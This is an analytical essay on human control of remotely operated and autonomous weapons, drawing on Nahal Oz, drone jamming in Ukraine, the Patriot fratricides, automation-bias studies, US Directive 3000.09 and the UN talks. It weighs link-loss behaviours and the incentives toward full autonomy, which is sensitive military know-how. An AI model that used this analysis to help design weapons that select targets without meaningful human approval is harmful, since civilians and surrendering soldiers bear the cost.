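A remotely operated gun could fail in several ways that morning. A direct hit could wreck it. An undamaged gun could lose its camera, which left the operator unable to aim, or its connection, which left the operator unable to see or fire. The Israeli military told families that an officer at Nahal Oz was trying to shoot at gunmen by remote control. The BBC reports that the screens in the operations room began to go dark as the attackers shot the cameras.

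No one has published a count of how many guns failed in each way. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, finds that sensors and remotely operated guns in some towers stopped working, but notes that Israel has not released a detailed account. He based his own account on videos, official statements and news reports. Footage suggests that Hamas used more than 100 small drones, though he says this number is difficult to confirm.

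Reports also differ on which drones did the damage. The Independent attributes it to 35 single-use attack drones that Hamas says it launched. Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) cites a source who says that Hamas's single-use drones caused no significant damage, and Page could not find independent evidence that Hamas launched the 35. The videos show small quadcopters dropping explosives, so these doubts don't apply to those attacks. The quadcopters probably did most of the damage.

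*Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, says that Hamas managed to "paralyze the entire communications infrastructure". That claim seems too strong. It appeared less than three weeks after the attack, and Carchidi, writing the same month, describes communications as partially disrupted. Even a partial loss could disable several guns at once if they shared a tower.

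Sharing a link makes it more likely that an attacker will disable every gun at once. Suppose 30 guns each have a separate link, and an attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance of cutting each one. The chance of cutting all 30 is about one in a billion. If all 30 guns depend on one tower, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of disabling it, the chance of losing every gun is also 50 per cent. The attacker disables an average of 15 guns in both cases.

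Spare towers reduce this risk only if they don't all depend on the same power supply or control room. Israel National News reports that an army inquiry found the Nahal Oz operations room was visible to the enemy, and that Hamas had collected a lot of information on it. The region's five surveillance balloons might have provided another view of the border, but only three were working. BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* found that some surveillance equipment was already out of action or easy to destroy.

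Carchidi argues that the technology mostly did what its designers intended and that the failure was human. The army had thinned out its troops on the border because it expected cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns to make up for them, and Hamas exploited the lack of backups. His argument is persuasive about the guns, because a remotely operated gun that loses its link is useless until somebody restores it, while a soldier in a tower can still see and shoot without a radio. But soldiers in the towers would have faced the same drones and snipers, and some would have died.

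### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides try to break each other's links every day. Researchers have estimated total drone losses more often than losses caused by jamming. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In a 2025 report on the third year of the war, they wrote that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming contributes to both figures, but so do gunfire, bad weather, faulty equipment and pilots' mistakes.

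Suppose 70 out of 100 drones fail and jamming causes half of those failures. Removing the jamming would raise the number that arrive from 30 to at most 65, and probably fewer, since some of the drones that were no longer jammed would fail for another reason. To reach the 75 per cent success rate that people reported to CSIS for autonomous navigation, the software would have to prevent 45 of the 70 failures. Either jamming causes almost two-thirds of the failures, or the software also makes up for other problems, such as poor flying.

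With terminal guidance, the pilot has to decide before jamming cuts off the picture. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming by replacing the radio link. The drone unreels a thin glass fibre as it flies, and this carries the picture and commands. Light travels through 20 km of fibre in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the cable itself adds almost no delay. Of the common ways to counter jamming, this one keeps the pilot in control for longest, because the pilot can see the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears.

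The drawbacks of fibre-optic control are mostly physical. The spool adds weight, which leaves less for the battery or payload, and its length limits the drone's range. Trees, wires and vehicles can snag or cut the fibre, and the pilot then loses video and control at the same time. The fibre also does little to help one person operate several drones, since each drone needs its own cable and pilot. Fibre-optic drones are no harder to shoot than other drones, and a ground robot that turns back can drive over its own cable.

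A relay, such as a second drone or a radio on a mast, can also pass the signal over a hill that would otherwise block it. But each relay adds another thing that can fail. If a signal has to cross three links and each works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work together only 86 per cent of the time. Losing a relay that serves ten robots can also disconnect all ten, which is the same weakness the Gaza towers had.

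### The night Starlink went down

Satellite internet solves several of these problems. The terminal points at the sky, so a hill between the robot and its operator doesn't block the link, and jamming it from the ground is harder. Starlink, the network Ukrainian forces use most, has satellites in low orbits, which keeps the delay far below the 1.6 s reported in the Fakhrizadeh case.

On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX, which runs it, blamed internal software that operates the core of the network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had carried out missions without a video feed. He said the outage showed the danger of relying on one system and called for other means of communication.

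This failure affected robots hundreds of kilometres apart at the same moment, which is the worst case in the fan-out calculations, and it did not require an enemy to find a tower or fly a drone. Units that controlled their drones by local radio could keep flying, but commanders who watched the video over the internet lost the feed.

Brovdi did not report how many robots stopped or were lost. Even a robot that nobody attacked would have used power while it waited. The illustrative ground robot with a satellite terminal uses 100 W while standing still, so in two and a half hours it would use 250 watt-hours, a quarter of what it needs for an 8 km drive home. If its operator had kept only a small reserve, it would have run out of power on the way.

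A backup radio would help during a short outage, but only if it is already on the robot and operators have practised using it. Ukraine's dependence is also political, because a private foreign company decides where and to whom it provides the service.

### What the robot does without its operator

However good the link is, somebody has to decide in advance what the robot will do when it fails. There are four basic choices.

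| Link-loss behaviour | Where it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot among civilians, or a short gap in the signal | The robot becomes an easy target, blocks the road or leaves soldiers without its gun |
| Return | A scout or an empty supply robot with a known route back | The mission fails, the robot needs spare power and working navigation, and it may lead the enemy to its crew |
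| Finish the last order | A delivery, or an attack on a fixed target | The operator can't cancel if the situation changes |
| Act alone | Shooting at drones or missiles in a closed area | Software makes the decisions, and nobody can correct its mistakes |

Stopping is the cautious choice for a ground robot, and it was Testa's rule for the US Army's weapon stations. But many drones can't stop, because a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving or come down. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs down.

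A robot that loses its link can return home only if it can still determine its position. A jammer that blocks the operator's signal may also block satellite navigation, and false navigation signals could send the robot to the wrong place. Returning can also reveal where the crew is. NAE reports that the drone analysts Dronesec noticed a greyed-out return-to-home icon in a video from a Hamas drone and thought the operator might have switched the function off for security. If so, Hamas preferred to risk losing the drone rather than let it fly back to the person who launched it.

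A designer can combine these behaviours by setting a waiting time. If the Uran-9 had stopped for a minute before turning back, it would have waited out all 17 short losses and turned back only during the two long ones. The right waiting time depends on where the robot is, since waiting ten minutes may do no harm on a quiet track, but a minute may be too long in front of an enemy position.

The gun and the wheels can also have separate link-loss settings instead of one for the whole robot. A robot that loses contact could then stop firing at once and still drive itself to cover. This protects bystanders without leaving the robot in the open, but it leaves soldiers who were depending on the gun without its support.

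When a robot loses its link, letting it finish its last order does little harm if the order was to deliver water. If the order was to attack, the risk depends on how much can change before the robot arrives. A bridge will still be there after half an hour, but a truck may have driven away and an ambulance may have taken its place.

When a robot acts alone, its software can choose a target that no person has seen. Whether this works does not determine whether it is lawful, but an army under heavy jamming has a strong practical reason to try it.

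Suppose an army launches 100 drones, and 80 per cent of those that can complete an attack hit something. Without jamming, every drone keeps its link, so what a drone does after losing its link makes no difference. With heavy jamming, 30 drones keep their link to the end, 40 lose it after the operator has marked a target, and 30 lose it before the operator has marked one.

| Link-loss behaviour | Hits without jamming | Hits with heavy jamming |
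|---|---|---|
| Stop or return | 80 | 24 |
| Finish the last order | 80 | 56 |
| Act alone | 80 | 80 |

Jamming therefore changes which behaviour gets the best results. An army loses no hits by keeping a person in control of every attack unless the enemy jams the link, in which case requiring the link to last until the end of each attack loses it 56 hits. It can recover more than half of these by letting drones finish their last order after the link fails, but can recover the rest only by letting software choose targets.

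The example favours the software by assuming that a drone acting alone finds a target as often as a person does, and by counting every hit as a success. If the software picks the wrong target one time in ten, about two of its 24 hits will be on something else, perhaps a civilian car or a friendly vehicle. With the link gone, there may be no video of these mistakes, so a unit that counts explosions near enemy positions could easily miss them. The example also ignores the drones that return, which the army can use again.

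Better links weaken the incentive. If a fibre-optic drone could reach the same targets with the same payload, it could get all 80 hits with a pilot watching each one. In practice, some targets are beyond the cable's reach, some cables break, and the army needs a trained pilot for every drone in the air.

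## Whether a person's approval amounts to control

A pilot who watches an attack on video sent over a fibre-optic cable may still not have checked the target. On the Predator turret, the operator presses a button once to approve an engagement that software has prepared. Whether that press is a decision depends on what the operator knew and was free to do at that moment.

### What an approval needs

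Suppose the software on a ground robot draws a box around a pickup truck, labels it military and aims the gun at it. The operator needs enough time to look at the truck itself and at whoever is standing near it. Two seconds may be enough to see that the box contains a truck, but probably not to see that the people climbing out are carrying a stretcher.

The operator also needs information from sources other than the software's marking, such as the view from a drone overhead or a report that a farmer uses this road every morning. Without it, the operator can only check whether the picture fits the label, and a farmer's green pickup may fit the label well.

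An operator who knows how the software fails can tell when to doubt its labels. If it tends to mistake civilian pickups for military ones at long range in fog, the operator should not put much trust in its labels in those conditions, even if its average accuracy is high.

Approval also amounts to control only if the operator can realistically refuse. An operator who lets a truck go may have to explain the decision if the truck was carrying a mortar, while nobody is likely to question an approval that went well. Ukraine's ePoints scheme rewards units for confirmed hits, but presumably not for holding fire.

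In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. The pressure is real, but people don't always give in to it. In the gunner simulator studies, some participants stopped trusting an aid that raised too many false alarms.

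### One wrong proposal in 50

A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect check is worth. Suppose software proposes 1,000 engagements and 20 of them, or one in 50, are wrong. The operator approves every correct proposal and catches half of the wrong ones. The operator then approves 990 engagements, of which 10 are wrong, or one in 99. In general:

wrong share of approved engagements = e × (1 − c) / (1 − e × c)

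Here e is the share of proposals that are wrong, and c is the share of those errors the operator catches. The table shows what happens if haste halves c, and if the operator stops checking.

| Errors caught | Approved engagements | Wrong engagements | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 990 | 10 | 1 in 99 |
| 25% | 995 | 15 | 1 in 66 |
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

Haste raises the number of wrong engagements by half but the approval rate only from 99 to 99.5 per cent, a change a commander would hardly notice. Even a perfect operator would approve 98 per cent of the proposals, so a high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness unless the software's error rate is also known.

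An army could directly measure how often operators catch errors by inserting known errors into the system's proposals during training. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check.

The example generously assumes that operators approve every correct proposal and that all errors are equally easy to catch. Real operators refuse some correct proposals. If they refuse 5 per cent of them, the army loses 49 good engagements to prevent 10 bad ones. That is well worthwhile if the bad engagements are shots at ambulances, but not if they are shots at birds. Fog or a convincing decoy can also fool the software and the operator at the same time, so the errors that reach the operator may be the ones people are worst at catching.

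Better software doesn't necessarily make the operator's check more useful. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled scans of cluttered bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Good software also makes errors rarely. Suppose the software improves until only one proposal in 500 is wrong, and the operator, who now hardly ever sees an error, catches only a fifth of them. Wrong engagements fall from 10 per 1,000 proposals to 1.6, but the errors the operator prevents fall from 10 per 1,000 proposals to 0.4. It would be hard to persuade a commander that preventing so few errors justifies delaying every shot.

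### Experiments on deferring to software

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system. They compared five arrangements, ranging from participants deciding alone to the system deciding everything. In the three between, the system recommended a choice, acted if the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide without it.

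People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked manually. They noticed the relevant facts about as well, but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. The loss was smaller when people kept some part in the decision, which favours approval over merely watching.

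The experiment tested whether people could take over from a system that had obviously stopped working. A wrong targeting proposal comes with no such warning, so an operator also has to notice the error. The loss of understanding is still relevant to an approval, because an operator might see a man beside the road without realising that he is trying to surrender.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments closer to the military case, with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a quick series of pictures, each marked as friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants said whether it had been friend or enemy and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds.

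When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their choice in roughly two-thirds of cases, and accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong. Participants had also made their own judgement before hearing the robot's, which designers might expect to protect against automation bias.

But the picture had disappeared by then, so participants could not check it again, as an operator with live video can. It is not obviously unreasonable for someone who barely remembers a mark to defer to a confident second opinion. The study is better evidence of what happens when people approve something without independent information than of how they behave with targeting aids in general.

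Training may change how much people defer to AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

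If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short course might be worse than none, since it could move them from suspicion to excessive trust. But it may well not hold, because the participants were members of the public who answered a survey and were not under fire, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how one recognition program fails. None of these experiments involved trained soldiers approving proposals from real software, so they don't provide a catch rate that an army could use in the formula.

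A report on Israel's Lavender system in Gaza suggests that human checks in war can be hasty. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) cites Lavender as a controversial example and rightly distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, because it only helped to identify people as targets. In +972 Magazine in 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts examined targets independently.

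If one proposal in ten is wrong, an operator would have to catch 91 per cent of the errors to reduce the share of approved proposals that are wrong to one in 99. Checking that the target is a man can't catch nearly that many.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry, the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because its criteria were too broad. The Tornado didn't respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

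The person who approved that shot had more time than many drone operators get. But the crew had little information from elsewhere, because most of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. Their training had focused on reacting to typical threats, not on spotting false alarms. A crew that thinks a missile is about to hit its own radar will also believe that holding fire could get them killed. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's flight path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

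On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes that a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. By Scharre's account, the commander meant to prepare for a shot, but the order had the effect of approving one.

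A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It added that dozens of batteries tracking tens of thousands of flights could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault would sometimes kill someone.

The same batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were therefore friendly aircraft, even though the error rate per flight was tiny. Iraq's air force didn't fly during the invasion, so practically every aircraft in the sky was friendly. A crew that kept this in mind would have had good reason to doubt any proposal to fire at something moving like an aircraft, but the software obscured that reason by classifying the aircraft as a missile.

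### Where the US directive draws the line

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and prioritise possible targets and suggest them to the operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

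By this test, assisted aiming with an approval button is semi-autonomous, however carefully or carelessly the operator decides.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. It allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from review.

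Other parts of the directive come closer to setting the conditions for a real decision. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, armed forces must train the operators, and the controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum rate at which operators must catch errors.

The 2023 text appears to be current. The president ordered an update in June 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in August, still treated the 2023 version as governing. Its author, Gerald Mako of Cambridge University, wants the Pentagon to specify when commanders may take humans out of the loop, especially under jamming.

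### A locked-on drone without a link

Suppose jamming cuts the link after a drone has locked onto a truck, so the pilot can no longer call off the attack. Under the US definition, the drone is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck and the software only guides the drone to it. Guided missiles that need no further commands after launch fall into the same category.

Under the directive's original 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its communications link was not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The weapon could therefore finish its attack on the marked truck, but it could not look for a different truck after losing the first.

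The harder cases arise when the operator marks something less specific than one truck.

| What the operator chooses | What the software chooses | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| One truck seen on video | The path to the truck | Semi-autonomous |
| A column of trucks | Which truck to hit | Semi-autonomous, if the column counts as a specific group |
| A site, such as a fuel depot | Which object at the site to hit | Open to dispute |
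| An area on a map | Anything in the area that it recognises as a target | Autonomous |

Defenders of terminal guidance can fairly point out that artillery crews can't recall a shell either. A shell may be in the air for most of a minute, longer than a drone needs to cover the last kilometre, yet people don't generally call shells autonomous.

But a shell lands where it was aimed, while a locked-on drone follows its target. If the truck drives into a village after the link is lost, the drone follows it between the houses, whereas a shell aimed at the road would land behind it. Approving a moving target therefore amounts to approving a strike wherever the target goes before the drone reaches it. The operator can allow for this by refusing to lock onto a truck that is approaching a village, but this again requires time and a wider view than the one inside the targeting box.

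### What Ukraine's rules require

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the requirement is an internal rule for units and suppliers, but outsiders would then find it hard to check what the rule covers.

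Small Wars Journal describes the rule more strictly, as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. This can't be literally right, because Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a drone regiment in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, told reporters that his unit's systems lock onto targets and guide themselves over the last metres. 24 Kanal, which relays his comments, also quotes him as saying that the unit doesn't use drones that select and hit targets without an operator. So the rule is probably about who confirms the target.

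If a pilot confirms a target from a kilometre away and then loses the link, the confirmation comes half a minute before impact, which is debatable as the "final stage". The Sky Sentinel turret reportedly fires by itself, so either the rule doesn't cover guns that shoot at drones, or the crews approve engagements in some way that isn't in the press reports.

### The reported test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published a claim that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode", in which the drones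 flew to a set area, searched it with onboard AI and attacked what they found, and nobody could watch or recall them.

Human pilots later flew other drones over the area to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats this as confirmation that the drones killed two Russians, which is more than the evidence supports. No video of the attack is public. The later flights could show bodies and a damaged truck, but not necessarily what had hit them or when, because both sides were also using artillery and piloted drones in the area.

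If each of the three targets was hit by a single drone, the success rate was 30 per cent, and nobody has said what the other seven drones hit. An academic quoted in the original report concluded that the test must have shown that human involvement works better militarily. This is a reasonable guess, but 24 Kanal attributes the lack of a follow-up to the rules, and a single test of ten drones couldn't have proved it.

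It may not have been the first such attack either. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, though the panel didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test. Its official position is that it doesn't field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, but other officials at the same event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. In August Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays the interview, mentions the 2024 killings in the same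 sentence as the Crimea tests, but doesn't make clear whether Fedorov confirmed the killings. A former minister's account of the Crimea tests is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's story, and it suggests that the official position was already out of date or that Kyiv doesn't count tests as fielding.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, because investigators had the wreckage. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports findings by The New York Times. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final target. The drone had no antenna for remote control. Its small Nvidia computer held unencrypted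 data, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes them as deaths without a human in the loop. That is overstated in one respect, because people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose the object within it. The table lists this arrangement as disputable.

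Removing the last human step may not have caused the deaths. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and blew up beside people sheltering below. A pilot with good video might have avoided the wall, but would then presumably have flown on to the propane tanks of a working petrol station in a city. Requiring a person's approval gives little protection if that person is willing to attack such a place.

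The case does weaken one argument about accountability. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may leave little evidence, since there are no operator logs or video feeds. Here, investigators learned from the drone's code what it was looking for. A manufacturer can easily prevent such a discovery next time by encrypting the data.

### What the UN talks had reached

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 its group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

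Negotiators reached consensus after the US and Russian delegations had several requirements removed in the last stage of the talks, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays The Washington Post. One required a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike, and was the part of the text closest to a rule on approval. The others required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably".

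In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Any one state can block a decision. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine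 was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes her calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because states have agreed to draft something after more than a decade of discussion, but it may not be binding.

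### How much to ask of the operator

Militaries that treat approval as sufficient control have a better case than their critics sometimes allow. The operator's approval is only one of several human decisions. Commanders have already chosen the area, the type of target and the rules for firing, and they remain legally responsible for the result. People without software also shoot at the wrong things, so the fair comparison is with a frightened gunner looking through a sight. If the software proposes wrong targets less often than that gunner picks them, an operator who catches even a quarter of its errors reduces mistakes further.

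The argument depends on an error rate that armies don't publish, and on commanders being able to foresee what the software will propose. The commanders of the Patriot batteries did not foresee that the system would classify a Tornado jet as a missile.

The Red Cross bases its position on the law, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. All of these depend on circumstances at the time. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. The Red Cross therefore wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

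This argument is strongest for weapons aimed at people, because surrender, injury and civilian status depend on behaviour and context, which a list of object types can't capture. It is weaker for weapons aimed at a Shahed drone over the sea. The proposed bans would also not cover most assisted operation, because an operator approves each target, and a state could comply by adding an approval button. Campaigners who care about the quality of the decision also need rules on approval, such as a duty to verify the target from separate information. The deleted clause would have been a suitable place for them.

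Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones to hunt Shaheds, in which a person acts only at the last step. When journalists asked whether he would like to automate that step too, he said he would like it very much. If all 64 drones attacked within four minutes and one person had to confirm each interception, that person would have less than four seconds for each. The check would add little to what a radar track already shows about a large drone flying towards a city, and a late confirmation could let a bomb through.

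He has an obvious commercial interest, but his argument works for interceptors. It doesn't apply to the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which were looking for soldiers and trucks. He said of that mission, "Everything it sees will be killed." A commander might tolerate this in an area with no civilians or friendly troops, but there would still be no one to notice if a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

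### A stable arrangement or a stage on the way

Jamming and a shortage of soldiers push armies away from requiring a person's approval. Under jamming, a drone that can choose its own target is more useful than one that needs a person to the end. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. Fedorov, while still minister, said that Ukraine needed to get drone operators off the battlefield.

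Operators can leave the battlefield and still take part in the decision. Fedorov's nearer-term goal was to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, which protects them and keeps their approval. But it also makes them more dependent on long-distance communication links, and each failure of those links strengthens the case for his final goal of full autonomy.

Switching from one arrangement to the other can also take very little, and the drones near Bakhmut reportedly needed only a change of mode. A tank takes years to replace, which gives officials time to write rules for it, whereas a software update can change within a week what a drone may attack. An opponent can't see from outside which mode a drone is in, so each side has reason to assume the worst. Small Wars Journal warns that rival swarms reacting at machine speed could escalate a fight before anyone could stop it, like a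 sudden stock market crash.

However, assisted operation has lasted longer in Ukraine than would be expected from the pressures alone. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the army had a working autonomous mode in 2024, was short of soldiers and faced heavy jamming, yet two years later its units still described a person taking part in every attack. Rules may partly explain this. Practical concerns probably matter too, since commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops, and fibre-optic cables have reduced the need for drones that act alone.

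Navies have let the Phalanx gun fire automatically at missiles for decades, but have not let guns fire automatically at people. Militaries could likewise stop requiring human approval for firing at drones and missiles, where it contributes least, and keep requiring it for people and vehicles for a long time. The Crimea tests fit this pattern, because fuel stores and equipment fall between the two groups. But the split may not last, because Phalanx is an expensive gun mounted on a ship, whereas cheap recognition software can go onto millions of drones and already has categories for infantry.

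Approval can also become a formality without anyone deciding to abolish it. The Cipher Brief describes safeguards that survive in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. An army might first require approval for each truck, then for each column, and later let the software proceed unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. At the first two stages, officials could truthfully say that a human selects every target. Logs of how long operators looked, what else they consulted and how often they refused would show the change, but no army in these accounts publishes them.
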